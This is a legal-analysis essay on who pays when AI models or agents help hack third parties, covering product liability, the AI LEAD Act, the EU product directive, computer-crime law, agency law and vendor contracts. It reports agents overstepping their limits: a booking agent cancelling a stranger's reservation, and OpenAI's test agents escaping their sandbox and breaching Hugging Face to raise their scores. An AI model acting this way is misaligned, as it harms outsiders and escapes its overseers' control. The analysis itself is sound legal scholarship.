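Some courts call a design defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test does little to help a hacked firm. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the makers of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser allegedly used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court asked what farmers, the ordinary buyers, would expect, and the fertiliser was no less safe than that. A programmer who buys a coding assistant likewise knows that it can find flaws in code.

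Most states now use some form of risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits. Under the Restatement's version, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. UC Law San Francisco professor Robin Feldman similarly said in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) that courts will weigh an alleged defect against what the fix would do to the product.

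The manufacturer might propose a stricter filter for everyone, or an identity check before the assistant does security work. To use invented figures, suppose a vendor has 20,000 customers who do lawful security work, and intruders using its model cause $20m of losses a year.

- The filter halves those losses, which saves $10m. It also blocks enough honest work to cost each tester $2,000, or $40m altogether.
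- The identity check cuts the losses by 40 per cent, which saves $8m. Running it costs $50 per tester, or $1m. Another 1,000 testers can't or won't pass, and each loses $5,000 of work, so the total cost is $6m.

The filter stops more intruders, but only the identity check is worth its cost, so the manufacturer should base its case on the check. But if a quarter of the intruders stopped by the check did the same damage with another company's model, the saving would fall to $6m and the check would only break even.

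The check would also depend on software that recognises security work, so an intruder could avoid it by tricking the agent into treating an attack as something else. It might have stopped the amateur whose logs OALABS recovered, because he was using the account of a web developer who had no obvious reason to hold clearance for security testing. It would be less effective against someone who stole a verified tester's key.

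Feasibility should be the easiest part to prove, since OpenAI and Anthropic already use measures of both kinds. A vendor could still argue that neither design was ready when it released the older model an intruder used. Judges usually assess a design as of the time of sale, a time that is clear for a car but much less clear for a hosted model that the vendor can change every day.

California puts more of the burden of proof on the vendor. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

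An intruder's misuse does not automatically defeat a product defect claim, because a maker has to design for misuse it can reasonably foresee, and large vendors can plainly foresee hacking. But they only need to take reasonable design steps against it, so a determined intruder's success doesn't prove a defect. A failure-to-warn claim is nearly useless, because the intruder wants the result the warning would describe and the victim never sees the product.

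In design-defect cases, strict liability ends up close to negligence. The main difference is that commercial sellers can be liable for a defect that someone else created, so a careful deployer might have to pay for a flaw in the vendor's model, although many states protect sellers that had no part in the design.

### The argument that outputs are speech

If a model's output is speech, the First Amendment might bar a lawsuit over it. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides what to remove from a website.

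The question is still open. The widow in the Florida State litigation has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Older cases suggest the free-speech defence will be weak for agents that carry out attacks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession no AI vendor would make. A vendor has a reasonable speech argument when its assistant explains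 how a type of attack works, but a much weaker one when its agent logs in to a stranger's server and copies the files.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the product question by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), the bill from Durbin and Hawley, would cover every AI system, including software that runs on the vendor's servers. It also goes beyond negligence. A claimant could win by proving any one of the following:

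1. The developer took too little care over the design, and this caused the harm.
2. The developer took too little care over instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
3. The product did not match an express promise, and this caused the harm.
4. The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way, and this caused the harm.

The fourth route is strict liability, and the claimant needs no contract with the developer. For the first route, the bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design unless the design is manifestly unreasonable. Lawyers would argue over whether that requirement also applies to the fourth.

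Several other provisions of the bill would help victims of an intrusion. Its definition of "design" includes a model's unexpected skills, so a vendor could not avoid liability by saying that nobody had set out to teach the model hacking. Its definition of "harm" includes financial injury, which would remove the economic loss problem. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, which could matter to victims of a hacker who used a Chinese model. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before enactment if the lawsuit began afterward.

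The bill uses "deployer" for anyone who operates an AI system, including an intruder. Deployers who deliberately misuse a system or substantially modify it would be liable as developers. The company that sold a coding product to the intruder who attacked the manufacturer could leave the case if it had done neither and a solvent model vendor was already a defendant. If the vendor were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, that company could have to pay instead.

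The manufacturer might still get nothing under the bill, because the section that creates the right to sue names only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The bill's definition of a claimant does include companies, though, and its findings mention harm to businesses. The manufacturer's customers could probably sue over their stolen records, but the manufacturer might have to rely on state law, which the bill would mostly leave in place.

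None of this is close to becoming law. WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill seems to have gone no further. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

States could act sooner, but they are mainly concerned with users. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes Assembly Bill A5607, which would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers strictly liable. The provider's duty would be to avoid "injury to a user", and a hacked firm is usually not a user of the chatbot that helped the intruder. The bill went to the Assembly's appropriations committee in October.

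### The European Union's new product rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 defines software as a product. According to its recitals, which explain the text, this includes software that runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Models already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can count as a new product. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

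If a deployer builds the vendor's model into its own product, both can be liable, the deployer as maker of the finished product and the vendor as maker of a defective component. An injured person could claim the whole loss from either.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Those requirements mostly protect the product itself from hackers. An assistant may meet all of them and still help attack other people's systems, so a victim would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect better resistance to misuse. This argument is easier to make than it was in *Gaines-Tabb*, where the court relied on the farmer's expectations, because the directive's test is based on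 what the public at large is entitled to expect, and the public includes people who don't use the product.

The rules on evidence favour the victim more than in most European systems, where parties have little power to demand each other's documents:

- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets.
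- If the vendor fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, once the claimant shows that they are likely.

Under Article 13, a company's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a product's cybersecurity weakness. An intruder who tricks a model past its safeguards would be doing something similar, so a vendor with a defective product could not reduce what it owes by arguing that the intruder committed a crime. The victim would still have to prove that the defect helped cause the damage, or have the court presume it. The vendor can rebut any presumption the court makes.

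The manufacturer cannot use these rules, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and pure economic loss cannot support a claim by itself. The manufacturer and its insurer bear the whole $4.0m. An intrusion that injured a hospital patient or wiped a family's photographs could lead to a claim against the vendor.

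The directive does not bind England. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, but it is unclear whether that includes hosted software. The Act also excludes damage to business property.

### People whose data the intruder took

Most people affected by an intrusion lose control of their personal data. The directive's recitals distinguish a leak from the destruction or corruption of data, so a customer whose address and bank details the intruder copied has no claim under the directive.

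That customer can claim compensation for financial and emotional harm from an infringement under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The claim is against whoever was responsible for the data, usually the hacked firm. After hackers broke into Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that fear of future misuse can count as harm. The agency has to prove that its security was adequate, though the break-in alone does not prove that it was inadequate.

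Individual awards can be small. In a November 2024 case about scraped Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation for loss of control alone. If 10,000 of the manufacturer's customers each won that much, the manufacturer would owe €1m. It could not recover this under the product directive, so the European rules would tend to add to the manufacturer's loss but not the vendor's.

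A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the manufacturer. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, by businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A hacked company in the EU therefore depends on national fault rules, which vary widely on economic loss.

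### A ruling on outsiders

The San Francisco cases could produce the first appeals court ruling on whether a general-purpose chatbot is a product. Most of them concern harm to users, so a ruling might not cover harm to strangers. The Florida State cases raise both threshold questions, but federal judges there have to apply Florida law as they understand it. Only the Florida Supreme Court can settle what that law is, though a federal appeals court can refer the question to it.

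To win a design-defect claim, a hacked firm needs the Florida Supreme Court, or its counterpart in another state, to hold that a missing safeguard can be a design defect even when a criminal exploited it and the victim was not a user. If the court holds that design duties protect only users, the firm's claim will fail even if ChatGPT is a product.

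## Who answers when the user did not ask for a break-in?

When an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, the vendor cannot argue that an intruder's crime caused the loss. But the hacked firm's claim under computer-crime law is weaker, because that law is aimed at people who meant to get in, and perhaps nobody did.

### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked it to move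 him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that any user could cancel another user's reservation and tested this by removing the person in first place. It told Andrew he had "moved from #4 to #3 already" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which advises the public on cyber security, noted the next day that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it. The agency relied on ABC's report, which seems to be based largely on Andrew's own account, so some details may be wrong.

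### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test and set the task, so it was in effect vendor, deployer and user. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes OpenAI's statement that the models ran "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

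OpenAI meant to seal the agents off from the internet, apart from an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. A later lawsuit draws much of its account from reports that OpenAI and the research group METR published in August. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the sequence it alleges:

- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.
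- On 26 June they seized administrator control of it.
- On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised installation offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 10 and 11 July agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials and a malicious dataset to get into its servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several clusters of machines.

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the hacking to get data that would raise their test scores. Some of their recorded reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

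These dates are worse for OpenAI than the ones it first gave. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert written before the August reports, dates the agents' escape to 9 July. If the lawsuit is right, they had been reaching the internet for about six weeks by then, and OpenAI had already shut down the tool they used.

Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left some test environments online. Meta reported a similar case and attributed the mistake to Irregular, the outside company running the test.

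### The suit of 29 September

According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100m and the agents' full records, and its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face has not sued, and nothing obliges OpenAI to agree to the request.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first suit, against OpenAI's operating company and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that they broke section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime statute. Among other things, the section forbids accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code.

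Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue for compensation. LASST is neither, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a private claimant can challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. The claimant must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach.

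That may be enough for LASST to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer after the association spent staff time opposing one of the insurer's policies. The time has to serve the organisation's existing mission, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI accidents is LASST's normal work.

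LASST is not suing for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not provide. It wants an injunction that stops OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, including through its agents. The word "knowingly" limits what LASST would gain, because OpenAI could say it hadn't known about another accidental escape. LASST also asks for a wider order against unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, which might cover how OpenAI runs its tests.

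OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The complaint seems to be the latest public step in the case, with no reported ruling by early December 2026. A public enforcement case is also possible, because 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the breach (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

### The November suit against five companies

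In November 2026 four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The two cases are easy to confuse because Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* also lists LASST among the lawyers and relies on the same competition law.

LASST's own case concerns one company and, mainly, one breach. The November case challenges the development of frontier models as a whole. It cites several incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, as evidence that the companies cannot control their systems. A court could dismiss the November case as too broad and still find that OpenAI broke section 502. Neither suit would compensate a hacked firm.

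### The defence that California removed

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI autonomously caused the harm. LASST expects OpenAI to say that the agents did the hacking, which the section rules out as a defense.

Several defences remain:

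- The defendant's conduct did not cause the harm.
- The harm was not foreseeable.
- Somebody else shares the fault, such as a user, another company or the victim.
- Any other ordinary defence applies, such as a missed deadline for suing.

The law also does not change the claimant's burden of proof. If a statute requires knowledge, the claimant must still prove it, and a company that says "we did not know" is denying part of the claim rather than blaming the AI. Section 1714.46 therefore helps a claimant more in a negligence case, where a vendor might otherwise argue that the agent's unexpected choice broke the chain of causation.

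A hacked firm in California could use the same section against a user like Andrew, because it covers people who "used" the AI. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that such laws don't accept the AI's autonomy as a complete excuse, but they also don't settle how the user and the developer should divide the loss.

### What computer-crime law requires a defendant to know

Cohen and colleagues try to get around the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's intent requirement by using section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that running a model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and a path to the outside world, could be reckless. But recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI will say that it intended its agents to stay inside.

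The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness. In 1988, Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread across thousands of computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to do damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a software update that had unintended effects on a car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

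Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant in Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the user "accesses" Amazon and that the assistant is only a tool. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court limited this holding to the facts before it and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026).

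The ruling would probably protect Anthropic from a computer-crime claim over the gym, since Andrew was the user. But it could hurt OpenAI, because if an agent is a tool, somebody has to be using it, and at Hugging Face that could only have been OpenAI. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also warns that a vendor faces more risk when its own systems connect directly to the site. OpenAI would still argue that the court was describing an assistant that follows a user's directions, and that nobody had directed its agents to Hugging Face.

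The access element of Section 502 is easier to satisfy, because causing access is enough. The dispute is over the requirement to act "knowingly". According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly. That allegation is hard to reconcile with the Perplexity ruling, since a tool has no knowledge that a court could attribute to its owner. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

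Wilful blindness is hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. LASST's best evidence is that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after taking the compromised tool offline. If the staff thought they had fixed the problem, they were at most careless. If they knew that agents had been getting into outside computers and expected more of the same, a court could treat that as knowledge. It is also unclear whether they would need to have expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

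Prosecutors must prove intent or knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect this burden to be extremely high, because there is no evidence that the companies designed the models to hack into other networks. A June 2026 executive order directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases of illegal hacking with AI, but an executive order can't change what a statute requires.

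The same difficulty arises in England, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 generally requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the law where people recklessly or negligently release a system that does harm.

### When a principal pays for an agent's acts

Agency law can make one party (the principal) pay for what another (the agent) did, even if the principal knew nothing about it. The American Law Institute's Restatement on agency gives four main routes:

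1. The principal authorised the act, or ratified it afterwards by accepting it with knowledge of the facts.
2. The agent appeared to outsiders to have authority and used that appearance to do harm.
3. The agent was an employee acting within the scope of the job.
4. The principal was careless in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent.

The rule about employees matters most for unauthorised acts, since an employer can be liable for something it had forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and overturned it, against the company's written instructions. The company had to pay because he was doing its business, even though he did it badly. An employer is not liable if the worker had stopped doing the job to pursue his own purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own".

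Yao applies this to AI agents that change their own intermediate goals without checking with the user. Yao calls such a change "autonomous drift" and compares it to a frolic, which would tend to relieve the user of liability and leave the victim to seek compensation from the developer. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The task included arranging access but not the payment. Yao would have courts use the agent's log to find the point where the agent left the task.

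The comparison with a frolic is doubtful, though. The gym agent was still trying to get Andrew into a class, and OpenAI's agents were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test. Both look more like the bus driver than like a driver who goes off to visit a friend. If courts treated agents as employees, an agent that broke the rules to finish its task would nearly always be acting within the scope of its job.

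That result seems fair for OpenAI, which controlled the models, the task and the surroundings, but it is harsh on Andrew. The usual test of whether someone is an employer is control over how the work is done, and Andrew chose only the goal. He was more like a customer who hires an independent contractor, and customers don't normally pay for a contractor's wrongs. The same rule could help Meta, which might say it hired Irregular as a contractor. The firm that Meta's model hacked would then have to sue Irregular, or show that Meta chose or supervised Irregular carelessly.

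None of this applies directly to software. The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. Also, an employer pays for a tort that its worker committed, and a program cannot commit one. A court could get around this second obstacle by asking whether the act would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. Until one does, a hacked firm would do better to rely on the fourth route, carelessness by the person in charge, which is ordinary negligence.

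### The gym user, the deployer and the vendor

Andrew's first request was innocent because he had no reason to expect a break-in. His position was weaker by his second request, since he already had bookings months beyond the gym's limit and might have guessed that the agent was ignoring the gym's rules. After the agent told him how it had moved him up the list, any further request of the same kind would look deliberate. Australia's Criminal Code requires a person to know that the access or change is unauthorised, so his criminal liability depends on what the agent told him and when.

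The developers of OpenClaw give their software away, so the gym would probably find no deployer able to pay damages. A commercial deployer would be easier to blame, because it decides which actions need the user's approval. Yao suggests a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, under which an agent would check the limits of its task and keep a record of what it did. Requiring the agent to ask before cancelling a stranger's reservation would have taken almost no effort and prevented the harm.

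The vendor is worse off than in an ordinary intrusion. It cannot say it mistook a criminal for a security tester, because the request was harmless and the model chose the illegal method. It also cannot argue that the user would have switched to another vendor's model, because Andrew would have stayed fourth on the list.

The effect on the invented $4.0m loss is large. Suppose that a jury divides the blame as in the earlier example, with 60 per cent for the intruder, and that each party pays only its own share. Now suppose an agent causes the same loss unasked, the user is blameless, and the others' shares keep the same proportions:

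| Who bears the loss | Deliberate intruder | Agent acting unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder, who cannot pay | $2.4m | None |
| Vendor | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| Deployer | $0.4m | $1.0m |
| Manufacturer, for its own carelessness | $0.2m | $0.5m |

The manufacturer now collects $3.5m instead of $1.4m if it wins. It would still have to show that the vendor owed a duty to a stranger, and the economic loss rule could still defeat the claim. Section 502 avoids that rule by giving the owner of a hacked computer a right to compensation, but only against someone who acted knowingly. A firm that loses money when a careless company's agent breaks in without being told to can therefore have no claim under either negligence or computer-crime law.

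The real vendors could also point to the victims' mistakes. The gym's system let strangers cancel each other's bookings, and the agents got into Hugging Face with leaked credentials. Section 1714.46 allows both arguments.

### What would settle the matter

LASST's case could produce the first ruling on whether a company "knowingly" causes access when it keeps running agents that have already escaped, but the judge may dismiss the case on standing without reaching that question. Congress could extend liability to developers who should have known, as the bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would.

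A suit by Hugging Face would be a better test, because it owns the computers and could claim its costs. It has about two years from the breach to sue under the federal Act and three under section 502. Under either law, it could demand OpenAI's internal messages from 5 to 7 July, which should show what the staff understood when they restarted the tests.

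## Which losses do contracts move, and to whom?

If a hacked firm wins a judgment against a model vendor, the vendor will try to get someone else to pay it, starting with its own customers. Deployers accept the vendor's terms when they buy access to the model, and account holders accept the deployer's terms when they sign up. Both sets of terms usually address claims by outsiders.

The hacked firm hasn't agreed to the vendor's or the deployer's terms, so a clause that limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees doesn't limit what the firm can win in court. The firm usually can't sue under those terms either. OpenAI's services agreement, for example, gives no rights to third parties.

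A hacked firm may be the vendor's customer for unrelated reasons, though. OpenAI's business customers agree to arbitrate any claim "arising out of or relating to this Agreement or the Services". If the manufacturer's office staff use ChatGPT, OpenAI might ask a judge to send the manufacturer's lawsuit over a break-in to arbitration. Courts have resisted reading such clauses so literally. In *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to make a man arbitrate his complaint about DirecTV's calls. The arbitration clause was in his phone contract with AT&T, which bought DirecTV years after he signed.

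### What the published terms provide

Companies that build on Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and individual subscribers accept its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). OpenAI has a services agreement for businesses and its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals in most countries.

| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
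| Date | June 2025 | May 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Customer covers the vendor for | Claims related to inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy | Claims related to inputs, outputs, the customer's own application, or use that breaks the agreement | Almost any claim linked to the user's use | Claims linked to use, if the customer is a business |
| Vendor covers the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing | Nothing |
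| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, for both sides | 12 months' fees, for both sides | Six months' fees or $100 if greater, for the vendor only | 12 months' fees or $100 if greater, for the vendor only |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fees owed | None listed | None listed |
| Warranty of the service | None | Matches its documentation | None | None |
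| Ban on hacking | In the usage policy | Covers illegal use and violating others' rights | Names unauthorised access | Covers illegal or harmful activity |
| Stolen keys and accounts | Customer answers for all activity and must report a compromise | The same, plus a ban on trading keys | User answers for all activity and must report a compromise | User answers for all activity |

A newer version of OpenAI's business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The new version keeps the 12-month cap, and the passages on excluded damages that ConductAtlas quotes match the older text, but the wording of the customer's indemnity may have changed.

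The liability caps in the business contracts protect both sides, but they don't apply to indemnities, and the only indemnity that covers a break-in is the one the customer gives the vendor. A deployer's liability to the vendor for an intrusion is therefore uncapped, while the vendor's liability to the deployer is usually capped.

OpenAI's indemnity is wider than Anthropic's. It covers any claim related to the customer's own application, even if the customer followed every rule. Anthropic's covers only claims related to inputs or to a breach of its policies, and it does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. Neither indemnity has an exception for the vendor's carelessness, which the manufacturer would most likely have proved.

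A deployer would also struggle to show that the vendor broke the contract, because neither agreement requires the vendor to maintain any particular filter or to catch intruders.

Google and Microsoft sell models to businesses mainly through their cloud contracts. In recent versions, customers indemnify Google for use that breaks its acceptable use policy, and indemnify Microsoft for use that breaks the law or harms a third party. Both companies cap most other claims at about a year's fees. In their consumer terms, Google has limited its liability to $200 or a year's fees, whichever is more, and Microsoft has limited its liability to one month's fees, or $10 for a free service.

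### The copyright promise

Vendors accept some of the risk of what their models produce. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe, IBM and Shutterstock had promised to cover copyright claims over AI outputs, and JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reported that Anthropic had decided to do the same. These promises have exceptions and generally don't cover users of free versions.

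One reason for the difference is that a copyright claim may come from training data the vendor chose, which Anthropic's promise expressly covers, while a break-in starts with a customer, or a customer's customer, whom the vendor may never have dealt with. Corporate buyers also had a reason to demand copyright cover, since their own staff would be publishing the outputs, but few of them expect to be sued because a subscriber used the assistant to hack someone.

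That reason is weaker for a deployer, which routinely sells to strangers. A vendor could cover a deployer against hacking claims if the deployer kept the vendor's hacking filters on and closed accounts the vendor flagged. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) already set similar conditions for copyright cover, which lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features.

Deployers might argue that a hacking claim falls under a vendor's existing promise to cover intellectual property claims. If the intruder copied the manufacturer's secret designs, the manufacturer could sue for theft of trade secrets, which OpenAI's services agreement counts as intellectual property. But a deliberate intrusion would fall outside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises, because OpenAI excludes claims that would not have arisen without the deployer's application, and Anthropic covers only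 use that complies with its terms.

### Customers approved for security work

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets professional security testers apply to a Cyber Verification Program that gives them access with adjusted safeguards. The program can have its own conditions, but the Commercial Terms make no exception to the indemnity for customers Anthropic has approved.

A tester who attacks a client's network with the client's consent has probably broken no rule. But if the tester's agent strays onto a neighbouring business's server and that business sues Anthropic, the tester would probably have to cover the claim. The claim is related to the tester's inputs, even though Anthropic had loosened the safeguards. A two-person firm may not have noticed this risk, which a large security firm may accept as part of its trade.

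### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models usually come with a short licence instead of an account and subscription. The common MIT licence, under which DeepSeek has released several models, lets people use the model for almost anything, offers no warranty and disclaims all liability. It does not require users to indemnify the developer against third-party claims. Meta's licence for its Llama models does, but Meta would have to find the user to enforce it.

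The disclaimer in an open-weight model's licence binds only the person who downloads the model, so the hacked firm can still sue the developer. If the firm won, a developer that used the MIT licence would have no contract claim against anyone to recover the loss. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers owes the developer no indemnity, but it can't recover anything from the developer either, and the developer doesn't cover it against copyright claims.

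### Following the $4.0 million

Suppose a court orders the vendor to pay the manufacturer the full $4.0m, and the vendor's terms resemble Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The intruder clearly breached the vendor's rules by using the deployer's product to break into the manufacturer's systems, so the deployer must cover the judgment and the vendor's defence. An ordinary claim for breach of contract would be capped at the $1.2m in fees that the deployer paid last year, but the cap does not apply to this indemnity, so on paper the deployer owes all $4.0m.

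The deployer then tries to recover the money from the intruder, who is the account holder. If the deployer copied its terms from Anthropic's consumer contract, the intruder has promised to cover the whole loss. If it copied OpenAI's, the intruder, as an individual, has given no indemnity but can be sued for breaking the contract by hacking, with no cap on damages. Under either contract, the deployer ends up paying the $4.0m because the intruder has no money or can't be found.

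The contracts greatly increase what the deployer pays. In the earlier example, a jury put 25 per cent of the blame on the vendor and 10 per cent on the deployer. If the two shared the $4.0m in those proportions, the vendor would pay about $2.86m and the deployer about $1.14m. The indemnity moves the vendor's $2.86m to the deployer, even though the jury found the deployer less at fault.

The manufacturer might sue the deployer instead, perhaps because the deployer saw all of the intruder's work. A deployer that had paid the $4.0m could ask for the vendor's $2.86m share. But both vendors' liability caps cover claims between vendor and deployer over the service, so the deployer would recover $1.2m at most. It could recover nothing if the arbitrator treated the judgment as an indirect loss, which the terms exclude.

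If the intruder subscribes to the vendor's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex, there is no deployer. The vendor's only claim is against the intruder and is worthless, so the vendor bears the $4.0m loss. This weakens Kahn's prediction that liability would push vendors into selling directly to their customers' customers, because a vendor that sells direct can no longer pass losses on to a solvent deployer.

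### When the key was stolen

Now suppose a thief stole a vendor's API key from a small software developer and used it to attack the manufacturer. The developer paid the vendor $24,000 last year and owns $300,000 in total. As before, the vendor has paid the manufacturer $4.0m. The contract's definition of a user determines what the developer owes.

OpenAI's May 2025 text defines an "End User" as any party "who accesses the Services under Customer's Account". Read literally, that includes a thief. The thief's requests then count as the customer's content, and the developer, as the customer, must cover related claims without a cap. The developer could argue that the definition gives examples of people the customer has authorised, and a thief is not authorised. If that argument fails, the developer loses everything it has and the vendor bears the remaining $3.7m of the loss.

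Anthropic defines "Users" more narrowly, as the customer's own customers and end users, which leaves out a thief with a stolen key. Anthropic could still argue that the thief's use counts as the customer's, because a clause makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. If the arbitrator decided that this clause created an ordinary duty and not an indemnity, the developer's liability would be capped at a year's fees, or $24,000. California courts often resolve such doubts against whoever wrote the contract, but under Anthropic's terms neither party counts as the drafter.

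Both contracts also make the developer pay for the thief's usage. Paying that bill would raise the developer's cap, because the cap depends on the fees the developer has paid.

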